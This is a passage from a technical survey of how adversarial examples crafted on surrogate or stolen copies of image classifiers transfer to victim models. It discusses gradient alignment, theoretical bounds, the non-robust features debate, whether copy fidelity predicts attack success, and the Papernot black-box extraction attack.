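With that cap, the attacker takes the FGSM step, ε · sign(s), which uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The attacker gains on pixels where the surrogate's and victim's gradients have the same sign and loses where the signs differ, in proportion to the size of the victim's gradient at each pixel. A surrogate can therefore get all the relative sizes wrong and still produce a perfect one-step attack if all its signs match the victim's.

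A small cosine can still be useful on a real image. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 would be roughly eleven times better than a random guess. The attacker would still need five times the budget to match the white-box increase.

Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the victim's loss on the altered input, which isn't the same as the transfer rate. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, the victim makes a mistake only if its loss rises above about 0.69, where it gives each class a probability of one half. If the victim starts out 80% sure of the right answer, its loss is 0.22, and both the transferred attack's increase of 0.48 and the white-box attack's increase of 0.50 are just enough. If it starts out 81% sure, its loss is 0.21, and only the white-box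 attack succeeds. A small drop in alignment can therefore change the transfer rate a lot if the attack leaves many inputs near the threshold, and hardly at all if it pushes them well past it.

### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

Demontis and colleagues derive two measures from this formula and add a third.

Gradient size, ‖v‖, depends only on the victim, so the attacker can't change it. A victim with large input gradients is easy to fool with any reasonable surrogate. Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Within each kind, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool, even with white-box access. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different kinds of classifier, since the kind with larger gradients isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

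Alignment is cos θ, which depends on both models. It is the measure to use when choosing between surrogates, including surrogates of different kinds. In their experiments, attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were better aligned with the victim's.

Loss variance doesn't appear in the formula. It matters because real attacks usually take many steps and climb the surrogate's loss until they reach a peak. If the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data, that peak might move or vanish. Loss variance measures how much the surrogate's loss at a given point changes from one training sample to the next:

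V(x, y) = average of L² − (average of L)²,

where the averages run over surrogates trained on different samples. Suppose two retrained surrogates have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 at some altered image. The variance is 0.01, and the attacker has probably found a real weakness. If the losses are 0.1 and 4.1, the average is the same but the variance is 4, and the peak may be an accident of one training set. The victim, which learned from yet another set, may well not share it.

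Each surrogate in this study was trained on its own 5,900 digits with their true labels, and the attacker never queried the victim, so none of the surrogates was stolen. The derivation also applies to a stolen copy because it doesn't depend on where the surrogate came from. But a copy trained on the victim's outputs could have better alignment than these surrogates, and the formula can't predict how much better.

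### Why matching labels is not enough

A copy can match the original's labels on natural images (high fidelity) even if its output responds to changes in the input in a completely different way (poor alignment).

Suppose every stop sign in the natural data is red and eight-sided, and no other sign is red or eight-sided. Let x₁ measure redness and x₂ measure eight-sidedness, so that every stop sign is at (1, 1) and every other sign is at (−1, −1). The victim uses only colour and outputs "stop" when x₁ is positive. The surrogate uses only shape and outputs "stop" when x₂ is positive. Their outputs match on every natural input, so the surrogate has perfect fidelity by the usual test.

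The victim's gradient lies along x₁ and the surrogate's along x₂, so the cosine between them is zero. An attacker who wants to disguise a stop sign moves it from (1, 1) to, say, (1, −0.5). This fools the surrogate but has no effect on the victim, and a larger perturbation budget doesn't help if the attacker keeps following the surrogate's gradient.

Adding natural queries can't fix this, because the two features always appear together in natural data. A single query with a red sign of the wrong shape would reveal which feature the victim uses. Measuring agreement on random inputs would also expose the problem, since the models agree on only half of the points drawn uniformly from the square with opposite corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

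Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme mismatch. If a linear surrogate starts with zero weights, gradient descent updates the weights on x₁ and x₂ identically, because the two values are always equal in the data. The trained surrogate relies equally on both features, so its gradient points along (1, 1) and has a cosine of about 0.71 with the victim's gradient. The attacker can then fool the victim by moving the stop sign a little more than 1.41 units, whereas a white-box attacker would need to move it a little more than 1.

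Models can also have aligned gradients without agreeing on labels. Suppose one model labels an input "stop" when x₁ is above 0 and another does so when x₁ is above 0.5. They disagree on inputs between 0 and 0.5, but moving an input in the same direction along x₁ can fool both. Fidelity on natural images is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for gradient alignment, although training a copy to match the victim's labels may well improve both fidelity and alignment.

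### How far does the linear approximation reach?

The formula leaves out curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. If the victim's curvature is at most σ, the linear estimate of its loss can be wrong by up to σε²/2. Doubling ε therefore doubles the estimated increase but quadruples the possible error. In the example with gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), let σ = 10. At ε = 0.1, the estimate is 0.48 and the error is at most 0.05. At ε = 1, the estimate is 4.8 and the error can be as large as 5, so the estimate is of little use. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can still hold for larger changes if the model is linear or has little curvature.

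Small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the image. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, and the budget of 64/255 that Juuti and colleagues used on MNIST allows a distance of about 7. Over such distances, the cosine between the two models' gradients at the starting image is at best a rough guide to transfer, because an iterative attack depends on how well the gradients line up along the whole path.

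With cross-entropy loss, gradient size can also make a fragile victim look safe, because the loss is almost flat where a model is very confident. Suppose a two-class linear victim gives the right class a probability of 99.9%, with a score of 7 in that class's favour and a weight vector of length 10. Its loss gradient has a length of only 0.009, so the formula predicts that a move of length 1 will raise the loss by 0.009. In fact, the move lowers the score from 7 to −3, which flips the label and raises the loss to about 3. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by using the raw score as the loss.

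A rough surrogate causes a different problem. Suppose the victim's loss is x₁ and the surrogate's is x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂). The two never differ by more than 0.01, so the surrogate is a very close copy. But at (0, 0) the victim's gradient is (1, 0) and the surrogate's is (1, 10), so their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. An attacker who takes one step of length 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient moves almost entirely along x₂ and raises the victim's loss by about 0.01. An attacker who finds the surrogate's true maximum within the same distance moves almost entirely along x₁ and raises the victim's loss by nearly 0.1.

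Poor gradient alignment at a single point doesn't prove that a victim is safe. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRS* that two models' decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. In their theory, low alignment reliably limits transfer only when both models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly.

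### A lower bound on transfer

Yang and colleagues proved bounds on transfer that take smoothness into account. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted the lower bound to study what makes a good surrogate, and later corrected an error in their proof. They measure curvature on the data, whereas Yang and colleagues take the worst case over the whole input space. An example counts as transferring only if both models classify the original input correctly and both misclassify the altered one. With f for the victim and g for the surrogate, the corrected bound is

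The probability that an adversarial example made on the copy also fools the original is at least (1 − α) − (e_f + e_g) − [ε(1 + α) − c_g(1 − α)] / (ε − c_f) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_f)] · √(2 − 2S).

The attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α. The two models' error rates on natural inputs are e_f and e_g, and S is the smallest cosine between their gradients anywhere in the data. The bound assumes ε is larger than c_f.

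To fool the surrogate on any input, an attack must move the input at least a distance c_g along the surrogate's gradient. Moving an input at least a distance c_f along the victim's gradient always fools the victim. For a given attack, the calculation of c_g starts with the surrogate's lowest loss for any wrong label at the altered input. It subtracts the surrogate's loss for the true label at the original input, subtracts σ_g ε²/2 for curvature, and divides by the length of the surrogate's gradient. The smallest result over all inputs is c_g. The calculation of c_f is the same for the victim, except that it adds the curvature term and takes the largest result.

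If the surrogate's and victim's gradients have cosine similarity S, the unit vectors along them are √(2 − 2S) apart. A perturbation of length at most ε therefore moves at most ε√(2 − 2S) less along the victim's gradient than along the surrogate's. A perturbation that fools the surrogate moves at least c_g along the surrogate's gradient, so it moves at least c_g − ε√(2 − 2S) along the victim's.

Each term then has a clear role:

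- A higher fooling rate on the surrogate raises the bound, since an example that fails there doesn't count as a transfer.
- Natural errors by either model lower it, because both must get the original input right.
- Higher gradient similarity raises it by shrinking the square root.
- A smoother surrogate raises it through c_g, because less is subtracted for curvature. (Tests of smoother surrogates come later.)

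The bound is much less useful as an estimate. Suppose that the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes natural errors. The bound simplifies to

P(transfer) ≥ [c_g − c_f − ε√(2 − 2S)] / (ε − c_f),

which is above zero only if c_g exceeds c_f by more than ε√(2 − 2S). Even with a minimum cosine of 0.9, the gap must be more than 0.45ε. In effect, the input that is easiest to fool on the surrogate must need a longer push than the hardest one on the victim. And when that condition holds, the distance argument already guarantees that every example transfers.

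The bound is weak even for an exact copy. The copy's gradients match the victim's, so S = 1 and the square root disappears. But c_g and c_f are then the smallest and largest values of the same quantity, and curvature pushes them further apart. The bound is therefore zero or negative, even though every example that fools an exact copy also fools the victim. A probability is always at least zero, so the inequality adds no information. Zhang and colleagues mainly use it to identify which properties of a surrogate to study, and it is better suited to that than to predicting a transfer rate.

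Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound for targeted attacks:

P(transfer) ≤ (average loss of f + average loss of g) / [L_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²].

L_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's target label on an unaltered input, B is a ceiling on gradient size, S_max is the largest cosine and β is a ceiling on curvature. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, so it covers only small perturbations. It limits transfer because one perturbation can't point along two very different gradients at once. For example, suppose both average losses are 0.05, L_min is 3, εB is 1.4 and curvature is negligible. Transfer is then at most 16% if the largest cosine is 0, and at most 50% if it is 1.

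Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of CIFAR-10 classifiers to test whether smoothness matters in practice. When training only pushed the members' gradients toward right angles to each other, a 50-step PGD attack with ε = 0.01 reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%. When training also penalised large gradients near each image, accuracy under the same attack rose to 50.5%. This is indirect evidence about transfer, because the attacker had white-box access to the whole ensemble, and penalising large gradients makes a model harder to attack directly anyway.

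### Where might alignment come from?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the aligned gradients of separately trained networks to the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice, and that networks learn to rely on these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy.

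They define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · φ(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for each input:

average of min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. An example could be a faint checkerboard that is two brightness levels lighter in photographs of cats and two levels darker in photographs of dogs. A classifier could use it to tell the two apart perfectly, but an attacker who may change each pixel by up to eight levels can easily reverse it.

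This account fits the gradient formula. If a model's score is a weighted sum of features, its input gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients. Features that small input changes can reverse have large gradients for their size, so they contribute heavily to the total. Two models that rely on the same non-robust features with similar weights therefore have similar gradients, and an attack on one should work on the other.

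Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by training on images that look mislabelled. They slightly altered an image of one class, say a dog, until a standard classifier classified it as another, say a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat" and trained a new network on a dataset made this way. They tested this network on ordinary images with correct labels. They picked the new class at random in one version of the experiment and used a fixed rule in the other, such as changing every dog's label to "cat".

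| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because its visible content is misleading. A network that learned from the shape of the dogs would call every dog in the test set a cat. To do well, the network has to learn from the small alterations instead, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

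The experiment also partly resembles model extraction, although Ilyas and colleagues did not present it that way. Each altered image has the label the first classifier gives it, so the new network is in effect learning from hard-label answers to queries. It also learns the patterns that fool the first classifier. A real attacker couldn't create these queries directly, because doing so requires the first classifier's gradients.

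The account implies that models share weaknesses to the extent that they learn the same non-robust features. Architecture should matter, because it affects which patterns a network picks up easily, so similar architectures should be prone to similar attacks. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on fixed-rule data made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on ordinary images after this training were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often when trained normally. Five architectures are not many, and the comparison is a correlation, but it is the pattern one would expect if shared features cause transfer. (Direct tests of matching a stolen copy's architecture to the victim's come later.)

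### Objections to the features account

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. In a published response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that reflect flaws in one classifier and have no basis in the data. Those examples don't transfer, and a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. This result shows that the account doesn't cover all adversarial examples, but if anything it supports the account's explanation of transfer.

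Another response, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questions how much the relabelling experiment proves. Goh points out that the alterations might carry faint traces of robust features, and calculates that this leakage could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This objection is weaker against the fixed-rule version, because the robust features in the original images point to the wrong answer.

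Features may not divide cleanly into robust and non-robust. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two kinds are entangled, so a perturbation can look like noise and still be related to something a person would recognise. If so, a surrogate could share only part of a victim's sensitivity to a feature, and transfer would be a matter of degree.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), presents the most serious challenge for an attacker with a surrogate. They repeated the experiments with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or by recognising two altered versions of the same picture. They measured how well these networks classified images after training on only one kind of feature, relative to training on the full images. Across four training methods on CIFAR-10, the worst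 relative score was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features from a label-trained network were useful mainly to other label-trained networks.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50 networks when one was trained on labels and the other by comparing altered versions of images. Li and colleagues conclude that the training method affects transfer much more than the architecture does, and describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit a particular way of learning.

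If Li and colleagues are right, two models can share an architecture and be trained on the same images but have different weaknesses. A surrogate trained on the victim's labels should do best against a victim that was also trained on labels, and may do worse against a classifier built on a network trained without them. However, Li and colleagues trained their networks separately, without training any of them on another's answers. Training the surrogate on the victim's answers might close part of the gap.

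## Do copies that agree more with the victim produce better attacks?

In theory, two models can give the same labels on natural images and still respond very differently to small changes in those images. Trained copies may rarely differ from the victim that much, and researchers who study extraction often expect copies that agree more with the victim to produce attacks that transfer better. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, argue that a high-fidelity copy should have a decision boundary similar to the victim's, so its adversarial examples should transfer well. Several experiments have measured both agreement and transfer, and their results only partly support this.

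### Digits and road signs

Juuti and colleagues compared four ways of making queries, allowing each a little over 100,000. The basic method uses the surrogate's gradient to move each image away from its current label. Their own random-target method moves each image toward a randomly chosen class, by up to 64/255 per pixel. Their colour method ignores the surrogate and makes a whole colour channel brighter or darker. The line-search method, from earlier work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, uses no natural images. A quarter of its queries are random static, and the rest are points between those static images that lie near the surrogate's decision boundary.

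| Victim | How the attacker makes queries | Test agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Line search | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Basic | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Random target | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | Line search | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | Basic | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | Random target | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | Colour | 62.5% | 27.5% |

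On digits, the more faithful copy produces better attacks. But on road signs, attacks made with the most faithful copy transfer about a third as often as those made with the random-target copy, whose agreement with the victim is 15 percentage points lower. They also transfer less often than attacks made with the basic copy, whose agreement is only 16.9%.

Random agreement predicts transfer even less well. On digits, the line-search copy had the highest random agreement, but its targeted transfer rate was about the same as for random noise (1.0%). The other copies' random agreement stopped rising after 6,400 queries, while transfer from the best-trained ones began to rise sharply only after about 12,800.

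The digit result is also weaker evidence that higher fidelity improves transfer, because the basic and random-target copies differed in training as well as in queries. The basic copy used fixed settings from the original work. For the random-target copy, Juuti and colleagues searched for good settings and used dropout, which switches off random units during training. When they gave this better training to a copy that used basic queries, its agreement was 96.0%, less than a percentage point above the basic copy's, but its targeted transfer rate was 28.3%, nearly three times as high.

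A further comparison on road signs removes the difference in training, since all five copies had the same architecture, training method and number of queries. The victim returned only hard labels. The gradient-based methods differ in whether they move an image away from its label or toward a random class, and in whether they take one step or several.

| How the attacker makes queries | Test agreement | Targeted transfer |
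|---|---|---|
| Toward a random class, one step | 26.1% | 59.5% |
| Away from the label, one step | 39.6% | 59.3% |
| Away from the label, several steps | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| Toward a random class, several steps | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Colour | 63.9% | 9.5% |

The copies in the top two rows differ by more than 13 points in agreement, but their attacks transfer equally well. The colour copy again has the highest agreement and the lowest transfer rate. That rate is much lower here than in the earlier table (9.5% against 27.5%), so the exact figures depend on the set-up, but in both comparisons it is the lowest among copies built from photographs.

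Juuti and colleagues suspect that the colour queries raise agreement because contrast varies widely between the photographs. A copy that learns to ignore lighting will label more test photographs as the victim does, but it presumably learns much less about which changes would make the victim misclassify one sign as another. The method can only change brightness on digits, where it lowered both agreement (to 88.9%) and targeted transfer (to 6.4%).

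These differences matter mainly for targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on road signs, the attacks built on each of the five copies fooled the victim at least 98% of the time, including those from the copy with 26.1% agreement. With a perturbation budget as large as 64/255, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs a copy with very little fidelity.

Juuti and colleagues found that, on road signs, larger changes to the query images improved transfer but lowered agreement. They therefore treated the two as separate goals, using large changes for transfer and small ones for agreement.

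### Where agreement and transfer rise together

Zhao and colleagues provide some of the evidence that higher-fidelity surrogates produce better attacks. Before their attacker sends any queries, the surrogate learns general visual features from unlabelled images using one of four methods. Two are autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and rebuild it. One of these, the denoising autoencoder, rebuilds the image from a corrupted copy. The other two, SimCLR and MoCo, are contrastive methods, which learn to recognise altered versions of the same picture. The attacker then queries the victim on the images for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain.

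They tested transfer after 2,000 queries, using FGSM, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a victim with a different architecture (VGG). In the in-distribution case, the attacker had the victim's CIFAR-10 training images without their labels. In the out-of-distribution case, the victim was trained on ten classes from STL-10, another set of small photographs, and the attacker had only unlabelled pictures from outside those classes. The transfer rates below are for ε = 0.06, or about 15/255.

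| How the surrogate learned its features | Fidelity, in-distribution | Transfer, in-distribution | Fidelity, out-of-distribution | Transfer, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 41.3% | 58.6% | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.0% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.2% |
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 82.7% | 62.4% | 32.0% |
| MoCo | 76.4% | 82.6% | 74.5% | 32.8% |

The contrastive copies have much higher fidelity than the autoencoder copies, and their attacks transfer much better. But smaller differences in fidelity are almost useless for predicting transfer. MoCo's fidelity is 6 points higher than SimCLR's in one case and 12 in the other, yet their transfer rates are practically the same. The denoising autoencoder has slightly higher fidelity than the basic one, but its attacks transfer slightly worse.

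Even the large gap shrinks as ε grows. At ε = 0.15, the victim misclassifies between 86% and 90% of the attack images from each of the four in-distribution copies. A ten-class victim guessing at random would be wrong about 90% of the time, so a better copy has little room to show an advantage. The rates also include images that the victim would have misclassified anyway, and there is no random-noise baseline.

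Besides fidelity, the copies differ in their visual features. Each is also trained on different answers from the victim, because its own uncertainty determines the queries. Zhao and colleagues also copied commercial services, including a filter for adult images. Their copy matched the filter on 95.1% of test images after 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. However, they measured transfer only on victims they had trained themselves.

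In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) raised fidelity without querying the victim, by exploiting a hardware flaw to read some bits of its weights from memory. Their attacker knows the victim's architecture and has about 8% of the training images with their true labels. The surrogate keeps any weights that leaked completely, and training sets the others within the range their leaked bits allow. The longer the attacker reads memory, the more bits leak, which gives a series of increasingly faithful copies. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, attacked with seven-step PGD at ε ≈ 8/255.

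| Rounds of reading memory | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| 1,500 | 77.1% | 54.5% |
| 3,000 | 87.5% | 5.7% |
| 4,000 | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 0% |

This is the clearest case of fidelity and attack success rising together. It doesn't show that higher fidelity causes better attacks, because copying the victim's weights also brings the copy's gradients closer to the victim's. Other results suggest that the weights matter more than the fidelity score. After 3,000 rounds against a ResNet-34, a copy that used only the most significant bit of each weight had 88.2% fidelity, and attacks made with it reduced the victim's accuracy to 7.6%. A copy that used all the leaked bits had only 86.1% fidelity, but its attacks reduced the victim's accuracy to 5.3%. The difference is small, but it appeared again after 4,000 rounds.

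Copies with similar fidelity can also produce attacks of very different strength against different victims. A copy of a VGG-11 network with 86.6% fidelity left its victim with 17.2% accuracy, about three times the accuracy that the ResNet-34 copy, with 86.1% fidelity, left its victim. On road signs, a copy with 98.8% fidelity left the victim with 43.5% accuracy, whereas a white-box attack left it with 4.3%. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to the larger images, which give the attack more directions to search. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a copy with 64.1% fidelity reduced the victim's accuracy to 6.6%.

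### Agreement that doesn't come from the victim

High agreement can be a misleading sign of how well a copy's attacks will work. One road-sign copy in *DeepSteal* was built from only the architecture and some labelled photographs, without leaked weights or the victim's answers, yet it agreed with the victim on 98.0% of images. Adding the leaked weights raised agreement by less than a percentage point but cut the victim's accuracy under attack from 68.3% to 43.5%.

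Jagielski and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a much larger victim, trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained a network on the ordinary labels of ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, without querying the victim. It matched the victim on 93.9% of images, by a loose measure based on the five most likely classes. Training the same network on the victim's answers to all 1.3 million images raised this only to 94.6%. A fidelity score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a model trained without querying the victim.

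In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 surrogates for each of three CIFAR-10 victims. The surrogates reproduced the victims' correct answers much better than their mistakes, so fidelity was higher for more accurate victims. Test agreement therefore largely measures whether both models are good at the task.

A copy's general ability can change agreement and transfer in different directions. *Army of Thieves* (2023) describes five copies of one ResNet victim trained on CIFAR-10. All the copies started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker had 30,000 hard-label queries. The transfer tests used PGD with ε = 8/255.

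| Copy's architecture | Best accuracy | Best agreement | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.9% | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| ResNet | 74.2% | 75.3% | 97.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.6% | 81.3% | 71.6% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.6% | 87.1% | 54.8% |

The correlation between agreement and transfer across these copies is about −0.2. Five copies are too few to rule out a relationship, and the ResNet copy benefits from sharing the victim's architecture (discussed below). But the other four show no clear trend either. MobileNetV3 and DenseNet-121 agree with the victim almost equally often, yet their transfer rates differ by 19 points.

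EfficientNet-B2 is the only copy whose accuracy is higher than its agreement with the victim. It was the strongest of the five on ImageNet before the attack. *Army of Thieves* suggests that such a strong network may learn its own decision boundary instead of the victim's, so it could classify well without copying the victim closely.

### Equally faithful copies can still differ

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) starts from the premise that an attacker sees only some of the victim's answers, and many different copies may fit them about equally well. Baltz and colleagues extracted copies of several victims and made variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. For images and tabular data, they made 5,000 variants at each rate.

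On chest X-rays, fidelity stayed close to 96% at every rate. But as the rate increased, the share of X-rays on which at least one variant disagreed with the reference copy rose from about 30% to more than 70%. Results were similar for a text classifier. On census data, variants with similar fidelity also differed in how fairly they treated racial groups.

The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because no single variant disagreed with the reference copy on more than about 4% of the X-rays. With 5,000 variants each differing on a few images, it isn't surprising that most images are affected at least once. The more useful finding is that copies with the same fidelity score can still behave differently in other ways.

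It is still unknown whether this includes adversarial transfer, and Baltz and colleagues list it as an open question. One test would be to extract many copies independently, select those with nearly equal fidelity, and compare their transfer rates. Variants of a single copy would be less informative, because they share most of their weights and probably have similar gradients.

### Is fidelity a cause or a by-product?

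Higher test agreement is not enough to improve attacks on trained copies. On road signs, the colour queries raised agreement by 24 points over the basic queries but lowered targeted transfer by 50 points. Transfer can also rise with little or no change in agreement. Better training nearly tripled transfer on digits while agreement barely changed, and in the spiking-network experiment described in the section on probability outputs, transfer rose while agreement stayed the same. The simplest explanation for the positive results is still that fidelity causes transfer, and this must be true at the limit because every adversarial example made on an exact copy transfers.

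Fidelity could instead be a by-product of whatever makes the attack work. A copy can learn how the victim responds to small input changes from queries near the victim's decision boundary or from leaked weights. These often also raise its agreement with the victim on test images, so agreement and attack success rise together. If so, agreement gained in other ways should not improve attacks. That fits the colour copy, which probably gained its agreement by learning about lighting, and EfficientNet-B2, which probably gained much of its agreement from its own ability.

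Another possibility is that agreement matters but researchers measure it on the wrong inputs. Adversarial examples look like neither ordinary photographs nor random static. Juuti and colleagues made their successful random-target queries by pushing images toward random classes by up to 64/255. To test targeted transfer, they pushed images toward chosen classes with the same method and limit. The copy had therefore already been trained on the victim's answers to inputs much like those in the attack.

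The last two explanations are compatible, because queries that resemble the attack could improve both gradient alignment and agreement on perturbed images. Together they fit the results better than the idea that test agreement itself makes attacks transfer. But none of these experiments changes fidelity while holding everything else about the copy fixed, so the question remains open.

### Which measure would predict transfer better?

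Agreement on perturbed inputs is the obvious candidate for predicting transfer. If those inputs are the adversarial examples themselves, agreement is the same as targeted transfer. Suppose the surrogate assigns 600 adversarial images to the attacker's chosen wrong classes. Each image succeeds against the victim exactly when the victim gives it the same label, so if the two models agree on 200 of them, the targeted transfer rate among those 600 is 33%.

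In an untargeted attack, any wrong label from the victim counts as a success, so the transfer rate is at least as high as the rate at which the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate misclassifies 600 adversarial images. If the victim gives the same wrong label on 200 of them and a different wrong label on another 130, agreement is 33% and the transfer rate is 55%.

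Agreement on adversarial examples therefore predicts transfer very well but does little to explain it, because measuring it amounts to trying out the attack. This may not matter to an attacker, who could usually estimate the transfer rate to within about 10 percentage points by submitting 100 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 queries used to build the copy.

To learn why some copies produce better attacks than others, researchers need a measure of agreement that doesn't depend on whether the copies' own attacks transfer. One option is each copy's agreement with the victim on images perturbed by the same amount using a different model. Jagielski and colleagues measured something close to this, agreement on examples crafted on the victim, but there are no matching transfer rates to show whether copies with higher agreement produced better attacks.

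Any such measure of agreement should also cover the distance the attack moves the input. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) tested a student network trained to imitate several teacher networks. Its adversarial examples transferred well to a separate victim after a single step, but less well when PGD took several steps. The student's gradient probably pointed in a useful direction at the starting input, but the student had not learned the teachers' decision boundaries farther away. Agreement after a small change to the input could therefore overestimate how well a longer attack would transfer.

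Attacks that make very small changes could transfer poorly even from a copy with well-aligned gradients. Oliynyk and colleagues tried DeepFool, which looks for roughly the smallest change needed to cross the surrogate's decision boundary, and found transfer rates of only 0% to 16%. They suspect that the changes were too small. An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary can fool the victim only if the victim's boundary is in almost the same place.

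Their study of 540 surrogates could have shown how closely fidelity and transfer are related, but they left transfer out of their main comparison because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. No study seems to correlate the two across a large set of stolen copies.

The nearest evidence comes from surrogates that were not stolen. Zhang and colleagues found that a surrogate's smoothness and gradient similarity correlated much more strongly with attack success than did its accuracy or its own rate of being fooled. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examined a surrogate's robustness, meaning its accuracy under direct attack. The study picked one model at random from each tenth of a robustness ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. Correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With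 only ten models, correlations of that size could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

Neither study included fidelity to the victim, so they can't show whether it would add anything to gradient similarity and smoothness. Calculating gradient similarity requires the parameters of both models. The victim's owner could calculate it for a suspected copy, but an attacker would have to estimate the victim's gradients from additional queries.

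## How much do more queries, and better-chosen queries, help?

An attacker can make transferable adversarial examples without querying the victim. Demontis and colleagues trained their surrogates only on true labels, and repeated their experiment with 20% of the training digits, or 1,180 images. Simple surrogates, whose training penalised complexity more heavily, fooled the victims about as often when trained on the small set as on the full one. The team concluded that an attacker without query access can fool most classifiers if they can collect a little data similar to the victim's.

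No-query attacks can be very strong with more data. The 95.3% transfer rate in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues came from a surrogate that was not trained on the victim's answers.

Querying the target is worthwhile only if the copy produces better attacks than a surrogate the attacker could have trained without queries. Extraction studies rarely seem to make this comparison, so some of the transfer they report may not come from the queries.

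### Growing a dataset from a few images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration of an attack through a queried copy. Their attacker sees only hard labels, doesn't know the victim's architecture and has no large dataset. The attack works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of seed images, such as ten of each digit.
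2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Ask the victim to label the images, and train the surrogate on its answers.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by taking a small step along the surrogate's gradient.
5. Add the new images to the collection and return to step 3.

If the victim gives image x the label c, and F_c is the surrogate's probability for that class, the new image is

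x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)),

where λ is the step size. The surrogate's output changes quickly in this direction, so the victim's answers there should help to correct it. Queries made of random noise didn't work, and surrogates trained on them failed to learn the task.

As written, the formula steps in the direction that makes the surrogate more confident in the label. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the step every few rounds gave a closer copy. The version that Juuti and colleagues tested uses the gradient of the loss instead, so it always steps away from the label.

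The attacker's image collection doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can generate new images from only a random sample of the collection in later rounds. If each round after the third adds 400 images, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

The victims were digit classifiers that the researchers had created by uploading MNIST to automated training services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The companies hosted the models, and the researchers couldn't see their parameters. They altered all 10,000 test digits using FGSM with ε = 0.3, or about 77/255.

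MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of the altered digits, compared with about 5% of ordinary ones. The surrogate started from 150 seed images, which implies 9,600 queries after six rounds. Another surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was less accurate (67.0% against 81.2%), but its attacks still succeeded 78.7% of the time.

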